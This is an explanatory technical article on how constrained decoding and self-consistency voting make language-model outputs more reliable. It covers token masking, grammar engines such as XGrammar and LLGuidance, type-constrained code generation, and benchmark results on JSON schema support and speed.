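# Constrained decoding and self-consistency sampling for more reliable language model outputs

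## What do constrained decoding and self-consistency do, and what is meant by reliable?

Constrained decoding and self-consistency are techniques for making a large language model's output more reliable without retraining the model. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every continuation that would break a stated rule, so the finished text fits a required format. Programmers use it mainly when another program has to read the output. Self-consistency asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. It suits questions with one short answer, such as a sum, where one run of the model may go wrong and the next may not. "Reliable" means that the output fits the format in the first case and that the answer is more likely to be right in the second, and a technique can achieve one without the other.

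### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to each possible continuation. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or punctuation. An opening curly brace can be a token, either alone or combined with a quotation mark. English tokens mostly match words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy takes 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce. GPT-2, the early OpenAI model that Willard and Louf (2023) used for timing tests in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

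A language model generates text one token at a time. The software splits the prompt (the text the user supplies) into tokens and runs them through the model's neural network, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special end marker. Decoding is the procedure that turns the next-token probabilities into text, so an engineer can change the output by changing the decoding, without changing the network.

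The textbook's example starts with the words "So long and thanks for" and uses a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", the network runs again on the longer text and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

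Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, here "all", so the same model and prompt produce the same text every time. According to the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Greedy decoding can also miss the text with the highest overall probability, because the most probable next token may have only improbable continuations.

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so it would choose "All" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given point. Each unsuitable token is very improbable, but their probabilities add up, so plain sampling picks odd words often enough to spoil sentences.

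Temperature is the usual compromise, a setting that makes sampling more varied when raised and less varied when lowered. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. If u(i) is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token becomes

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. A small τ stretches the gaps between scores and pushes probability towards the front-runner. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A large τ flattens the differences until the choice is close to a blind draw. For the four-word example the effect looks like this:

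| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At any temperature well above zero, then, two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts.

Repeated runs of a model on the same prompt can produce different answers, particularly when the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Users first obtained it by including a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps spelled out, which the model then imitated. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to produce such chains by default. A model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers is called a reasoning model. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including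 the chain so far, so a different choice early in the reasoning can lead to a different answer.

### One invoice, two methods

Suppose a company uses a language model to read the invoices it receives, and its accounting program reads the model's replies. One invoice, from a plumber, lists 500.00 for labour and 300.00 for parts. Tax at 20 per cent brings the total to 960.00. The company has already paid a deposit of 200.00, so the total due is 760.00.

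The accounting program takes JSON as input, a text format for exchanging data as names and values inside braces. The company has written a JSON schema, a formal description of which names must appear and the type of each value. This schema requires one name, "total_due", with a number as its value, and allows nothing else. The right reply is `{"total_due": 760.00}`.

A model under ordinary decoding may well produce exactly that. It may instead produce "The total due is 760.00.", put a polite sentence before the opening brace, or write the amount as `"$760"`, which in JSON is text, not a number. A person would understand these three variants, but the accounting program would reject them.

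Constrained decoding prevents replies that break the schema. The schema acts as a grammar, a formal set of rules for which strings of characters are allowed, so this method is also called grammar-constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the software computes a mask, which marks every token as allowed or blocked by the grammar, and sets the probability of the blocked tokens to zero. If the schema requires a JSON object whose value is a number, for example, the reply cannot start with "The", and a dollar sign cannot follow the colon. The resulting output is valid, meaning that it satisfies the stated rules, whether or not its content is true. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists two cases in which a reply may still fail to match the schema: the model declines the request on safety grounds, or the text reaches a length limit before it is complete.

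The mask does not test whether a number is right. Both 760.00 and 960.00 are valid JSON, so a model that overlooks the deposit will return correctly formatted output with the wrong amount.

Self-consistency addresses that kind of slip. The company runs the same prompt, say, ten times at a temperature above zero, and the model writes a chain of thought each time. One chain adds the tax to the labour and parts, then subtracts the deposit. Another starts from the printed total. A third leaves out the deposit. Suppose seven of the ten runs end at 760.00, two at 960.00 and one at 800.00, the sum before tax. The software discards the reasoning, counts the final amounts and returns 760.00. This is the plurality answer, the one that more samples give than any other. It need not have a majority. If the samples split four, three and three, the answer with four would win. Agreement is the share of samples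 that give the plurality answer, here 0.7.

This vote does not control the format of the replies. If they are conversational prose, separate software has to extract the amount from each one before it can count the votes.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

In the simplest sense, "reliable" means that the output has a valid form, which a program can check against the schema without the invoice. Willard and Louf use the word this way when they describe reliable interfaces, which they obtain by guaranteeing the structure of the text. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) also uses this sense, with "100% reliability" meaning that every output in the company's tests matched its schema. In the same announcement, OpenAI warns developers that the values inside the JSON can still be wrong, for example when a step in an equation is mistaken.

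Reliable can also mean that the content is correct. Checking this requires knowing the invoice's actual total. Researchers usually measure correctness as accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a test set for which people have supplied the answers. A correct output may not be valid, such as "The total due is 760.00.", and a valid one may contain the wrong total, such as `{"total_due": 960.00}`.

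In the remaining sense of reliable, the model's agreement with itself is a fair guide to correctness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, appeal to the everyday experience that people are more confident in an answer when several different ways of thinking lead them to it. Testing whether a model's agreement deserves such confidence takes many invoices. Suppose the company checks a thousand by hand and finds that totals on which nine or ten samples agreed are nearly always right, while totals with only four or five votes are often wrong. Agreement is then useful, because the company can send the low-agreement invoices to a clerk. A stricter standard would require the level of agreement to match the accuracy, so that answers with an agreement of 0.7 are right about 70 per cent of the time.

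This last property is separate from accuracy. A model might read 95 per cent of invoices correctly and give the same total ten times out of ten on every invoice, including those it gets wrong. Its agreement would not help anyone find the errors. Another model might get a third of the invoices wrong but give scattered totals whenever it does. This second model is less accurate, but its level of agreement is a much better guide to which totals are wrong.

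Constrained decoding directly controls only the form of an output, by restricting which strings are allowed, though this may also change the content for better or worse. Self-consistency changes which answer the user receives, in the hope that the most common answer is right more often than a single one. It does not check the answer against the invoice. The vote also produces the agreement figure without extra computation, but how well that figure matches the probability that the answer is right depends on the model and the questions, and neither method directly controls this.

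### What the methods need, and where they act

Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that are set by training. Constrained decoding, as Willard and Louf describe it, works with any function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. Wang and colleagues stress that self-consistency requires no further training and no second model to judge the answers. A provider can also train the model. OpenAI trained one to follow complicated schemas, then added constrained decoding because some outputs still did not match.

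Neither method needs labelled answers, meaning correct answers that somebody has already recorded. The company can use both on an invoice that no clerk has ever read. (Wang and colleagues included a few worked examples in their prompts, but only to elicit a chain of thought, and the voting doesn't use them.) The company needs labelled answers only to measure how often the results are correct, or to check whether agreement is a fair guide to correctness.

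Constrained decoding requires a rule that a program can check on unfinished text, and access to the step where the software picks the next token. Self-consistency requires neither, but a program must be able to compare the answers, so that 760 and 760.00 count as the same vote. Amounts and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but summaries of a contract are not, since ten good ones will hardly ever match word for word.

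The methods also act at different levels. Constrained decoding acts on each token as a single output is generated, while self-consistency compares several finished outputs, however they were generated. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) similarly distinguishes token-level generation algorithms from meta-generation, its term for methods that call a model many times. A developer can therefore use both at once, for example by taking a vote among ten constrained outputs.

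### Origins

Decoders that enforce rules are older than today's chat models. Hokamp and Liu (2017) introduced a machine translation method in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* that forced chosen words or phrases to appear somewhere in the translation, such as a correction that a human translator had just typed in. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) offered a faster version. Another line of work, closer to the JSON case, comes from semantic parsing, the task of translating human language into a language that a computer can execute. Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner (2017), in *Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables*, built a parser that could produce only well-typed queries, so it never, for example, applied an operation on rows to a date. By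 2021 researchers were applying such rules to general pretrained models. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) constrained GPT-3 in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, and Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, constrained models that write SQL, the standard language for database queries.

Wang and colleagues at Google proposed self-consistency in 2022 as a replacement for greedy decoding in chain-of-thought prompting. They described it as a kind of "self-ensemble". In self-consistency, all the votes come from one model, whereas an ordinary ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models.

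## How does constrained decoding keep an output within the rules?

Constrained decoding adds one component to ordinary decoding: a checker, which keeps track of where the text so far stands in relation to the rules. For every token of the output, the software goes through the same steps:

1. It runs the network to get a score for each token.
2. It builds the mask from the checker's current state.
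3. It replaces the score of every blocked token with minus infinity.
4. It applies softmax, which gives the blocked tokens a probability of zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one.
5. It picks a token.
6. It appends the token to the text and updates the checker's state.

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, write the mask as a list of numbers that the software adds to the scores. If z(i) is the score of token i, and m(i) is 0 for an allowed token and minus infinity for a blocked one, the new probability of token i is

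q(i) = exp(z(i) + m(i)) / Σ exp(z(j) + m(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so blocked tokens drop out of the fraction. For an allowed token, the result is its original probability divided by the total probability of all allowed tokens.

Suppose that for the first token of the reply about the plumber's invoice, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, `{"` 0.25, `{` 0.05, and all other tokens a total of 0.10. Only `{"` and `{` are allowed to start the reply, so masking removes the rest and rescales these two from a total of 0.30 to 1. Their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17, so `{"` is still five times as likely as `{`. Masking preserves such ratios at each step, although it can change the relative probabilities of whole outputs.

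The mask allows a token if some further text could turn the result into a valid output. For example, `{"total_due": 7` is not valid JSON, but the checker has to accept it because it is the beginning of valid JSON. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that ordinary parsers and compilers can't do this check, because they process whole texts and would reject this one as incomplete. The checker allows the end marker only when the text is already valid. Together, these two conditions guarantee that the output is valid if generation stops by itself. The empty text can be extended into a valid output, and each allowed token keeps that possible until the text is valid and generation can end. The decoder can't get stuck, because vocabularies include all the common single characters and one of them will always fit. However, a length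 limit can still cut the output short.

Instead of masking, some systems draw a token, check it, and, if it breaks a rule, set its probability to zero and draw again. This gives the same probabilities as masking and is quick when the model's first choice is usually valid. In the worst case, however, the software has to try nearly every token in the vocabulary before the network can start on the next token.

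### Simple patterns and the token index

The simplest checker is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each character it reads. Software can convert any regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, into such a machine.

Willard and Louf use the expression `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*`, which describes a number as some digits, a decimal point and more digits, all of them optional. The machine starts in state 0. It is in state 1 after digits, in state 2 after the point and in state 3 after digits that follow the point. Their toy vocabulary has five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". If the model picks "1", then ".2", then "42", the checker goes through these states:

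| Text so far | State | Allowed next | Blocked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | ".", "42", ".2", "1" | "A" |
| 1 | 1 | ".", "42", ".2", "1" | "A" |
| 1.2 | 3 | "42", "1" | "A", ".", ".2" |
| 1.242 | 3 | "42", "1" | "A", ".", ".2" |

The token ".2" moves the machine twice, from state 1 to state 2 on the point and then to state 3 on the digit. The expression allows only one point, so the mask now blocks both tokens that contain one. Every part of the expression is optional, so it also matches empty text and a point on its own. A decoder enforces the expression exactly as the programmer wrote it, so it would accept either as a finished number.

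To build masks, Willard and Louf test every token in the vocabulary once, before generation begins. The obvious alternative is to test every token at every step, which for GPT-2 takes 50,257 tests per token of output. Some early software also reread the entire text from the start for each test, so the work grew as the text got longer. For each token, Willard and Louf's algorithm starts the machine in every state that can read the token's first character, then feeds it the remaining characters. If the machine can read them all, the algorithm adds the token to a list for that starting state. In this example, ".2" goes on the lists for states 0 and 1, "42" on all four lists and "A" on none.

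The finished lists form an index from states to allowed tokens. During generation, the software looks up the current state's list, and the average lookup time does not grow with the size of the vocabulary. Some machines have dead ends, which are states from which no valid output can be reached. To avoid them, Luan and colleagues put a token on a state's list only if it leads to a state from which the text can still be completed.

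The index takes time to build and memory to store. Willard and Louf report about 50 megabytes for a version of the Python grammar. The index holds a list of tokens for each state, and Luan and colleagues used an expression for email addresses with 43 states and one for web colour codes with 1,309.

A mask removes tokens, but it doesn't make the model use everything the rule permits. When Luan and colleagues generated 1,000 email addresses with a small Qwen model, the addresses passed through only 18.6 per cent of the machine's states. The rule allowed quotation marks around the part before the @ sign, but none of the addresses had them.

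### Nested formats and tokens that cross boundaries

A finite-state machine has no memory apart from its current state, which is too little for JSON in general. A JSON object can contain a list, which can contain further objects, to any depth, and every bracket must close in the right order. Suppose the model has written

`{"items": [{"price": 500}`

The next character may be a comma or `]`, but not `}`, because the list is still open. The checker must therefore track which brackets are open and in what order. A machine with a fixed number of states can track them only up to a fixed nesting depth. That is enough for the invoice schema, which has one pair of braces, but not for a schema in which an item may contain further items of the same kind.

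The usual solution is a stack, a list that the program changes only at its top end. The checker puts each opening bracket on the stack and takes it off when the matching bracket arrives. A finite-state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. It can check text against any context-free grammar, the type programmers use to describe JSON and the syntax of most programming languages. But the mask may now depend on the whole stack as well as the state, and the number of possible stacks is unlimited, so software cannot prepare a mask for each one in advance.

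Tokens make this harder, because a tokenizer splits text by how often character sequences occur, with no regard for grammar. *llg go brrr*, an account of the LLGuidance engine by its developers, gives the example `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, which one Llama tokenizer splits into 12 tokens. One of these, `":"`, ends a name, supplies the colon and starts a text value. The checker can allow it only if the name is complete and the schema expects a text value. In the invoice schema, `total_due` is a number, so the mask has to block `":"` after that name but allow `":`, which leaves out the last quotation mark.

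A token may also end halfway through a grammar symbol. In Willard and Louf's example, the model is writing the Python line `def foo(): pass` and has produced `def f`. A conventional parser would read `f` as a complete function name, but the next token could be `oo(`, which finishes the name and opens the list of arguments. The checker therefore has to allow for both a complete name and a longer one. For a token such as `}]`, it has to check the top two open brackets on the stack, not just the innermost one.

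### How current engines build the mask

Programs that compute masks are often called engines. Outlines, the library that Willard and Louf released with their paper, works out the allowed tokens for every state in advance. This makes generation fast, but a complicated schema can produce a very large machine and a long wait before the first token.

XGrammar keeps a stack but avoids checking most tokens against it during generation. At each position in the grammar, most tokens either always fit or never fit, whatever the stack holds, so the engine records these in advance. During generation, it checks only the few remaining tokens, such as `}]`, against the stack. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor for AI agents, programs in which a model calls external tools such as a weather service. Each tool has its own schema, and each request may offer a different set of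 tools, so a grammar prepared for one request is seldom right for the next. In the paper's simulation of 100 requests with randomly chosen tools, no complete grammar could be reused, but with 100 tools per request, 79.9 per cent of the grammars' component parts could be.

XGrammar-2 therefore stores the parts separately and shares them between grammars. It also replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, a method from 1970 that tracks all the partly finished grammar rules that fit the text so far. The number of states in a pushdown automaton can grow exponentially when a grammar is ambiguous, and the Earley parser avoids this. Finally, the engine postpones much of the preparation until generation reaches the state that needs it. Li and colleagues added these changes one at a time and measured the effect on a collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas:

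| Version | Preparation (milliseconds) | Each mask (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Earley parser only | 4,960 | 46 |
| + preparation on demand | 612 | 722 |
| + sharing between grammars | 535 | 334 |
| + compressed repetition | 5 | 126 |

Preparation on demand moves work from the start into generation, so each mask takes longer. The last change is that XGrammar-2 handles schema rules such as "at most 500 characters" with a counter and a small fixed number of states, whereas a simple engine creates a separate state for each permitted length.

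LLGuidance, which Microsoft Research developed between 2023 and 2025, prepares almost nothing in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. If the rule allows only digits, the engine rejects "a" once and skips "ab", "and", "ant" and the rest of that branch. It also checks in two levels, as compilers do. A fast finite-state machine recognises the smallest units, such as a quoted text or a number, and an Earley parser checks their order. The parser handles only 0.1 to 1 per cent of tokens.

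The tree helps less inside quoted text, where almost every token fits and few branches can be skipped. LLGuidance sorts tokens into groups beforehand, such as those of up to ten ordinary characters, and allows a whole group at once when the rule permits. Of about two million masks, 53.8 per cent used this shortcut and took 61 microseconds each. Another 44.6 per cent allowed very few tokens and took 28 microseconds each. The remaining 1.6 per cent allowed more tokens but could not use the shortcut, and they took almost a quarter of the total time.

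The developers of each engine report that theirs is the fastest. LLGuidance's developers give an average of 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start, and the documentation for LLGuidance 1.7.5, a 2026 release, repeats the 50-microsecond figure for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. LLGuidance's developers also found that the original XGrammar took under 8 microseconds for half of its masks but tens or hundreds of milliseconds for some others. Li and colleagues, who tested LLGuidance 1.2.0 on tool calls, measured about 250 microseconds per token in one format and over 1,000 in another. The workloads differ, and mask speed depends heavily on the grammar, so both sets of figures may well be right. Developers choosing an engine will learn more from testing it on their own schemas than from these figures.

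### Rules that go beyond syntax

The simplest rule beyond syntax is a list of allowed values. If a schema limits the currency to "EUR", "GBP" or "USD", the mask after the opening quotation mark allows only tokens that begin one of these values. Once the model has written "E", only "EUR" is possible.

Willard and Louf asked a GPT-2 model when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without restrictions, the model wrote a rambling sentence placing his birth around 1895, somewhere near Paris. When they restricted the answer to a four-digit year starting with 19, the model wrote 1952, which has the required form but is also wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

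A database query must use table and column names that exist in the database. A program can read these names from the database and write them into the grammar, so that the model cannot invent a column called `customer_age`. An SQL query names its columns before its tables, so when the model writes `SELECT price`, the checker can require only that some table has a column called `price`. When the model later names the table, the checker can block every table without that column.

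Types in program code are even harder to enforce. A type says what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or text, and in many languages a program that mixes types up will not compile. Mündler and colleagues found that about 94 per cent of compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by language models were type errors. The other 6 per cent were syntax errors, which a context-free grammar could have prevented.

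They built a checker for types. In one of their examples, the model has converted a text to a number, `num`, and has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects a text. A syntax checker and a type checker treat the possible continuations differently:

| Continuation | Syntax checker | Type checker | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocks | blocks | the bracket is still open |
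| `ber` | allows | blocks | there is no variable `number` |
| `()` | allows | blocks | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10` | allows | blocks | `num` is not a text |
| `.toString()` | allows | allows | none |

CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the study, wrote `, 10` when generating without constraints. The type checker has to block that but accept `num`, because a suitable continuation can still turn it into a text. It searches for one by starting from the type "number", trying each operation that the language permits, and tracking the type of the result. Accessing `.toString` gives a function, and calling that function gives a text, so the search succeeds and the mask allows the first characters of `.toString()`. The search could continue forever, because some operations produce ever more complicated types. The checker therefore abandons the most complicated ones, which means it occasionally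 blocks valid code.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on two standard sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from a description, type checking reduced compilation errors by 75.3 per cent on HumanEval and 52.1 per cent on MBPP. A perfect syntax checker would have reduced them by 9.0 and 4.9 per cent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, because most programs that fail their tests still compile. For example, the share rose from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval.

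The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let each model write without the type constraint and kept every program that compiled. They applied the constraint only when regenerating programs that had failed to compile. The constraint therefore couldn't harm programs that already compiled, and some of the gain in these results may come from the second attempt.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program from the first token. They used the same six models, three temperatures and ten runs per setting to produce roughly 100,000 programs. Free generation passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 settings, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 per cent of the HumanEval tasks without the constraint and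 72.3 per cent with it. Its constrained programs even compiled less often, partly because some reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens before they were finished.

The cause is that the checker blocks some valid code. Programmers call a checker sound if everything it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts everything valid. This one is close to sound but far from complete. For example, TypeScript allows a program to call a function that it defines further down, but the checker does not support this. In one task the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined afterwards. The checker let it write `is` and then blocked the rest. The model continued with `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it reached the limit. The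 checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints.

Biagiola and colleagues then used a complete syntax checker for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Here the constraint helped, by 2.5 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54 per cent for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97 per cent. The two studies support applying an incomplete checker only when the model's unconstrained output fails to compile.

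### What the checking costs in time

Constrained decoding adds work before the first token, when the software prepares the grammar, and again at every token, when it computes a mask. Much of this work can be done without slowing the output. The network runs on a graphics processor, which leaves the computer's main processor idle, so the software can compute the mask while the network computes the scores. The mask causes a delay only if it takes longer to compute than the scores. LLGuidance's developers say the software has 0.1 to 10 milliseconds to compute each mask, depending on the model, the hardware and the number of requests the server is handling.

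Slow masks delay output most on busy servers. In Li and colleagues' tests with XGrammar-2, Llama 3.1 8B produced 96 tokens per second for a single request, or one about every 10 milliseconds. Computing a mask in 50 microseconds takes half a per cent of that time. With 128 simultaneous requests, the model produced 1,938 tokens per second in total, so one step for the whole group took about 66 milliseconds. One processor thread computing 128 masks in turn needs about 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each. At 1 millisecond each, it needs 128 milliseconds, and the graphics processor spends half its time waiting.

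Preparation is the larger risk when schemas change often. On realistic tool calls, Li and colleagues measured preparation times of over 1,000 milliseconds for the original XGrammar and about 10 milliseconds for XGrammar-2. With XGrammar-2, complete replies took at most 6 per cent longer than without constraints.

The way a programmer writes the grammar also affects how much work it takes to compute the masks. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce identical masks, but that one can require far more work than the other. For example, one grammar for the set of all strings made of the letters a and b defines a string as either empty or a letter followed by a string. A checker reading from left to right can apply this grammar in only one way, and each new letter takes a constant amount of work.

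Another grammar defines a string as a single letter or two shorter strings joined together (with a separate rule for the empty string). Under this grammar, "aba" has two structures, since the join may come after the first letter or after the second. A string of four letters has five, and the number grows exponentially. Even with a compact way of storing them, the t-th letter adds t(t − 1)/2 new ways to split the text, which is 4,950 at the hundredth letter and 499,500 at the thousandth. The resulting mask never blocks either letter. The proof applies to engines that record every possible structure, which an engine does not need to do to compute a mask. Alpay and Senturk did not time any real engines. They also give a milder example, in which a redundant rule increases the number of states from 8 to 15.

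### The study that measured a large slowdown

Unlike the engine developers, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Isn't Usable* that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Each reply had to be a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

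Their main concern was correct answers that no program can read. With no instructions about format, the three models solved 77 to 85 per cent of the problems but never produced the required JSON. With a short instruction to reply in JSON, Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4 per cent of the problems, but none of its replies were usable. It had wrapped every JSON object in a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in chat messages, and the program that read the replies rejected it. GPT-4o did the same, with 95.7 per cent correct and none usable. A line of code that strips the fence would have rescued many of these replies. Constrained decoding would have prevented the problem, because JSON cannot start with a backtick.

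Yet the constrained replies did badly in other ways. The share that was both correct and in the right format was 52.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 32.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 15.3 per cent for Gemma. The mask forced the models to write JSON even though the prompt in these runs did not mention it. More than half of Gemma's replies were exact duplicates of one another. Galeone and colleagues, who work for the company Alomana, recommend their own system, which rewrites the prompt until the model keeps to the format and reached 84 to 87 per cent.

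The slowdown contradicts the engine developers' figures less directly than it seems to, because the developers timed the mask for a single step, while Galeone and colleagues timed whole replies, which take longer when they contain more text. Some of their rewritten prompts were faster than plain prompting by this measure because the replies were shorter. A constrained model that produces rambling or repetitive text up to the length limit will look slow even if every mask is instant.

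The server software is another likely cause. The models ran on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, but Galeone and colleagues do not say which version or which engine it used. vLLM's developers explain that in an older design, preparing a grammar or computing a mask for one request held up every other request in the same batch. When they added XGrammar as an alternative to Outlines, the time per token on a busy server fell by a factor of up to five. vLLM still switched back to Outlines for schemas that XGrammar could not handle, so a developer could end up with the slower engine without choosing it.

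The choice of engine alone can account for a difference this large. In Li and colleagues' tests of tool calls, the original XGrammar took about seven times as long as XGrammar-2 to complete a reply on the same models. However, most of the extra time was spent preparing new grammars. Galeone and colleagues used one format throughout, so an engine could have prepared its grammar once and reused it.

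## What can still be wrong with an output that follows the rules?

Constrained decoding guarantees that an output belongs to the set of strings the engine enforces, provided that generation stops by itself. That set may differ from the one the schema describes, because engines support only part of JSON Schema. The schema may also have no place for a reply the programmer would have wanted, such as "this invoice has no total". Even a reply that satisfies the schema may give the wrong amount.

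### Replies that end too soon

If a bill is for 760, a length limit can stop the model at `{"total_due": 76`. The accounting program rejects this text because the closing brace is missing. If the rule required a bare number instead of an object, the company would receive 76, which is valid but wrong. This can't happen with OpenAI's service, which requires every schema to describe an object at its outermost level.

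OpenAI and Anthropic both return a label that gives the reason generation stopped. For a reply that hit the token limit, OpenAI's label is "length" and Anthropic's is "max_tokens". Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Structured outputs*, recommends trying again with a higher limit. A program should check the label before it reads the reply.

Some rules make the output more likely to be cut off before it is complete. JSON allows any amount of white space between symbols. OpenAI still offers an older "JSON mode", which enforces JSON syntax but no schema, and warns that a model may fill the whole reply with white space if the prompt does not ask for JSON. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExtractBench*, a test of data extraction from PDF documents, that a model running short of space also cannot skip the remaining required fields, because the mask blocks the closing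 brace until the model has written them all.

### Schemas that the engine enforces only in part

JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, such as `minimum` for the smallest permitted number. An engine that does not support a keyword can reject the schema or ignore the keyword. If the invoice schema sets a minimum of 0 for the total and the engine ignores `minimum`, the model can still write -760.00.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured how often this kind of gap matters. They collected 9,558 schemas that programmers had written for real use, including descriptions of functions, settings for the server software Kubernetes and files from public code on GitHub. They counted a schema as accepted if the system processed it without an error, and as covered if the resulting output was also valid. Each open-source engine ran with the same small Llama model, produced one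 output per schema, and had 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and 40 to generate. OpenAI and Google's Gemini ran with their own models, so their figures for valid outputs are not strictly comparable with the rest. This table gives the percentage of schemas accepted, then the percentage with valid output, for three of the collections:

| System | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
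|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 |

For function calls, which have short schemas, the choice of system made little difference. On the large GitHub schemas, XGrammar accepted 69 per cent but delivered valid output for only 28 per cent, so less than half of the schemas it accepted without an error led to valid output. Outlines mostly failed by running out of time. OpenAI rejected 91 per cent of these schemas and delivered valid output for the rest. Rejection is inconvenient, but the programmer learns of the problem before being billed.

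A valid output does not prove that the engine enforced the whole schema, because the model may have followed a keyword that the engine ignored. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with examples of valid and invalid data in 45 categories. XGrammar let invalid data through in 38 categories and Guidance in only one, but Guidance failed to process some schemas in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. Some engines also blocked valid data, including Outlines in 16 categories and llama.cpp in 18.

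Guidance scored best on most measures, but the Guidance project hosts the benchmark. Most of the benchmark's authors work at Microsoft, where researchers developed the LLGuidance engine. The schemas are public, so rival developers can repeat the tests. The benchmark seems to have no later edition, and its figures for the commercial services are now out of date. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced wider schema support that November. The same month, Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced the feature for Claude, and the company extended it to more complex schemas in February 2026.

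All three services still support only part of JSON Schema. Their current guides, including Google's *Structured outputs*, set these terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest numbers | supported | not supported | supported |
| Optional fields | none; null instead | at most 24 | allowed |
| Fields that may be null | allowed | at most 16, counting other fields with alternative types | allowed |
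| Size of schema | 5,000 fields, 10 levels | must compile within 180 seconds | may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |
| Named exceptions | refusals, length limit | refusals, length limit, capital letters | none for form; values may be wrong |

The exception for capital letters concerns lists of allowed values. If a schema lists "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" with no error or warning, and a program that looks for an exact match will not find one. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalization in such comparisons. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries remove number limits from the schema and add them to the field's description, where the model can read them. Some of the libraries then check the finished reply against the original schema, which would catch the -760.00. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, accepts the keyword `default` but does not enforce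 it, so the default value may not appear.

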